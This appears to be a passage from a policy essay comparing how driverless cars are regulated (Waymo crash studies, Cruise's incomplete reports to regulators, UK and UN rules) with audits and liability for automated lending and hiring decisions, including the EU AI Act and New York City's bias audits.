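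The 95% figure rests on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths at all, and at least one person has died in a crash involving an empty Waymo. (In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, and the Waymo was one of them.)

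Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved no passenger, and estimated that this explained about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo has a strong reply. It says that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

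An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read the description of every reported crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo had 64 such crashes in nearly 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

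The result varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own study found a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different years, so they could both be right. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

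Together these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the same city streets. They provide no evidence about other companies, which don't publish enough mileage to calculate a rate. They also combine several years of software, so a recent update that made the cars worse could be hard to see. And Teoh and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep reading every description as fleets grow. Requiring all companies to report mileage by software version would solve most of these problems, and it would take little work because the companies already have the numbers.

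### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car had recorded all of this, and Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. The DMV said the employees showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that the employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. The employees did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left it out too.

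The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities commission and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

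The fines were tiny compared with that investment. Losing the permits did far more damage, and the DMV could take them away within weeks because Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate. But the DMV might have taken much longer to act if the other agency had not told it. NHTSA argues that verifying reports would delay them. A company could avoid the delay by sending its report of a serious crash with the vehicle's original video and logs, from a minute before the impact until someone moves the car. Officials could then check the company's account when they needed to.

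### British and UN rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving vehicle is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Prosecutors can charge the company and its senior managers with giving false safety information or withholding it, and the maximum sentence is higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong rather than to assign blame. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

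A UN forum approved the first international regulation on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, a device in each vehicle that stores safety data, and continuous monitoring after release. The regulation was expected to take effect in about a month (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, formal notice, 2026). The United States is not a party to the treaty that governs this process. A parallel set of rules exists for countries like it, but each would have to write those rules into its own law (Sidley, 2026).

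The UN regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, and the British Act uses "careful and competent" drivers as its standard. Crash statistics don't test this directly. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a system could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Regulators can instead simulate real collisions and compare the system's response with an attentive driver's, though the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

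### The applicants a lender never sees again

Suppose a lender uses software to choose among 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. In both groups, 90% of the people it accepts repay, so the lender concludes that the software is accurate and fair. The lender can see only the first three rows of this table. The last two rows show two different situations that would produce the same records for group B.

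| | Group A | Group B, if 350 would repay | Group B, if 190 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted and repaid | 270 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Rejected | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 80 | 170 | 10 |
| Share of good borrowers rejected | 23% | 49% | 5% |

In one situation the software turns away about half of group B's good borrowers, and in the other almost none. The lender could not find out which is true by collecting more data on accepted applicants. Retraining on those records could make the problem worse, since they would include none of the good borrowers the software had rejected.

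The lender can find out by accepting some applicants it would normally reject. If it made small loans to 60 of the 300 rejected applicants in group B, chosen at random, about 34 would repay in the first situation and only 2 in the second. The lender would lose money on the defaults, but it would learn whether the software works. It could also use credit records to follow rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere, although those people may be more likely to repay than the rest.

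Random acceptance is harder in hiring, because an employer won't want to give jobs to people it expects to fail. It can more easily interview a random sample of rejected applicants and have recruiters judge them without seeing the software's score. This tests whether the software agrees with recruiters, who may be wrong or biased themselves.

Benefits are different because the law defines who is entitled to them, so a caseworker can recheck a refusal and often establish whether it was right. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the decisions the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. A monthly recheck of 100 random cases would have exposed an error rate like that in the first month. The system followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the same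 check would work for AI.

### When people disagree about what is correct

Even complete data would not settle whether a hiring system is accurate, because employers disagree about what makes a good employee. A system trained on managers' ratings learns the managers' prejudices along with their judgement. One trained on how long employees stay may reject applicants who are likely to leave to look after children.

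People also disagree about what makes a system fair. In the last column of the table, 90% of accepted applicants repay in each group, so the software treats the groups equally by that standard. But it rejects 23% of group A's good borrowers and only 5% of group B's, which is unfair to group A by another standard. In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts are generally unavoidable. If the share of people who would repay differs between groups, an imperfect system can't equalise all the common measures of error at once. Lawmakers or the regulator therefore have to choose the measure of fairness and the largest acceptable gap between groups before an assessor tests the system.

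### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. For all of these except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system, and no notified body reviews the evidence. The provider checks its quality system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The provider of a biometric system can also avoid outside assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards.

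The Act justifies self-assessment by noting, fairly, that existing assessors have experience of product safety but not of risks such as discrimination. It presents self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later require notified bodies for these uses. But the provider still has a conflict of interest, and no crash or injury will later expose a poor assessment of hiring software.

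A vague purpose, such as "helps recruiters find talent", makes the assessment even easier to pass. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose in testable terms and report results in a standard form, so that buyers and authorities can compare systems.

The Act does give outsiders some powers. Once the high-risk rules apply to these uses in December 2027, employers and lenders will have to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Equality bodies can obtain the documentation that the Act requires, and can ask for a technical test if that documentation doesn't show whether discrimination occurred.

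### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has instead required employers to get a yearly bias audit from an outside auditor before using certain automated tools to screen applicants. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. In the lending example, the software accepts 40% of group B and 60% of group A, so group B's ratio would be 0.67.

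A ratio of 0.67 is below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The ratio would be 0.67 in both versions of group B, so it can't show whether the software rejects good applicants.

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with a bad audit result therefore has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

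Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants who never see a notice don't know they have grounds to complain.

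New York City's experience is weak support for self-assessment, because the city let employers decide whether they needed an audit. A better law would list the covered tools by function, such as ranking or rejecting applicants, and require every employer that uses one to register it.

### Who pays for crashes and discrimination

After a crash, the injured person normally knows that it happened, who was involved and roughly what it cost. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. California requires companies to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond.

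Research led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But NAMIC, an American insurers' association, says its members still need credible data on losses and repair costs before they can price automated miles differently, Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. With that data, insurers could charge lower premiums to companies with safer software.

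A rejected job applicant has much less evidence. To challenge a screening tool in the United States without proving intent to discriminate, she generally has to show that it rejects her group disproportionately. That takes data on the other applicants, which the employer or its supplier holds. EU law is more favorable to her, because once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But she may struggle to get those facts. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice turned down, had no right to learn whether it had hired someone else. The Court added that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

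Group claims can spread the cost of obtaining this evidence. Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American supplier of hiring software, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software. In 2024 a federal judge let him sue Workday as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Such cases are rare. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on unequal effects, so American applicants have to rely more on private lawsuits.

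### What to keep and what to replace

Most of the procedures apply to driving with small changes. Staged permits, monitoring and incident reports work because a crash is visible and the company can lose its permit or pay for the damage. Regulators mainly need mileage from every company, results for each software version, and original recordings of serious crashes. They can't wait for statistics on deaths before approving each update, so for very rare failures they still need simulation, analysis and independent safeguards.

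Testing before release is still useful for decisions about people, but it requires a different test, in which a regulator submits pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. Suppose the regulator sends 1,000 pairs to a hiring tool, which shortlists only the applicant from group A in 60 pairs and only the applicant from group B in 30. If the tool treated the groups alike, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The test needs no outcome data, and the regulator can repeat it after every update. It would miss discrimination through details that both applications in a pair share, such as a postcode or a career break, so the regulator also needs selection rates for real applicants.

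Staged release only partly carries over to hiring. If an employer runs the software in the background while recruiters make the decisions, it can later check the performance of hires the software would have rejected, but not of applicants the software would have chosen and the recruiters turned down. At each stage, the employer therefore also needs to hire a random sample of those applicants. After release, it needs to hire a random sample of the people the software rejects so that it can keep monitoring the software.

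Incident reporting and liability need to change the most. An organisation can't report a wrongful rejection that nobody has recognised, so it should tell every rejected person that software played a part and let them request a free human review. It should report how many decisions the reviewers overturn for each group. Many people will never ask for a review, so it should also report the results of its random checks. If it hasn't done those checks, a court should presume that a large gap in selection rates is unjustified until the organisation proves otherwise. Employers and lenders would then have a financial reason to find out what happens to the people they turn away.
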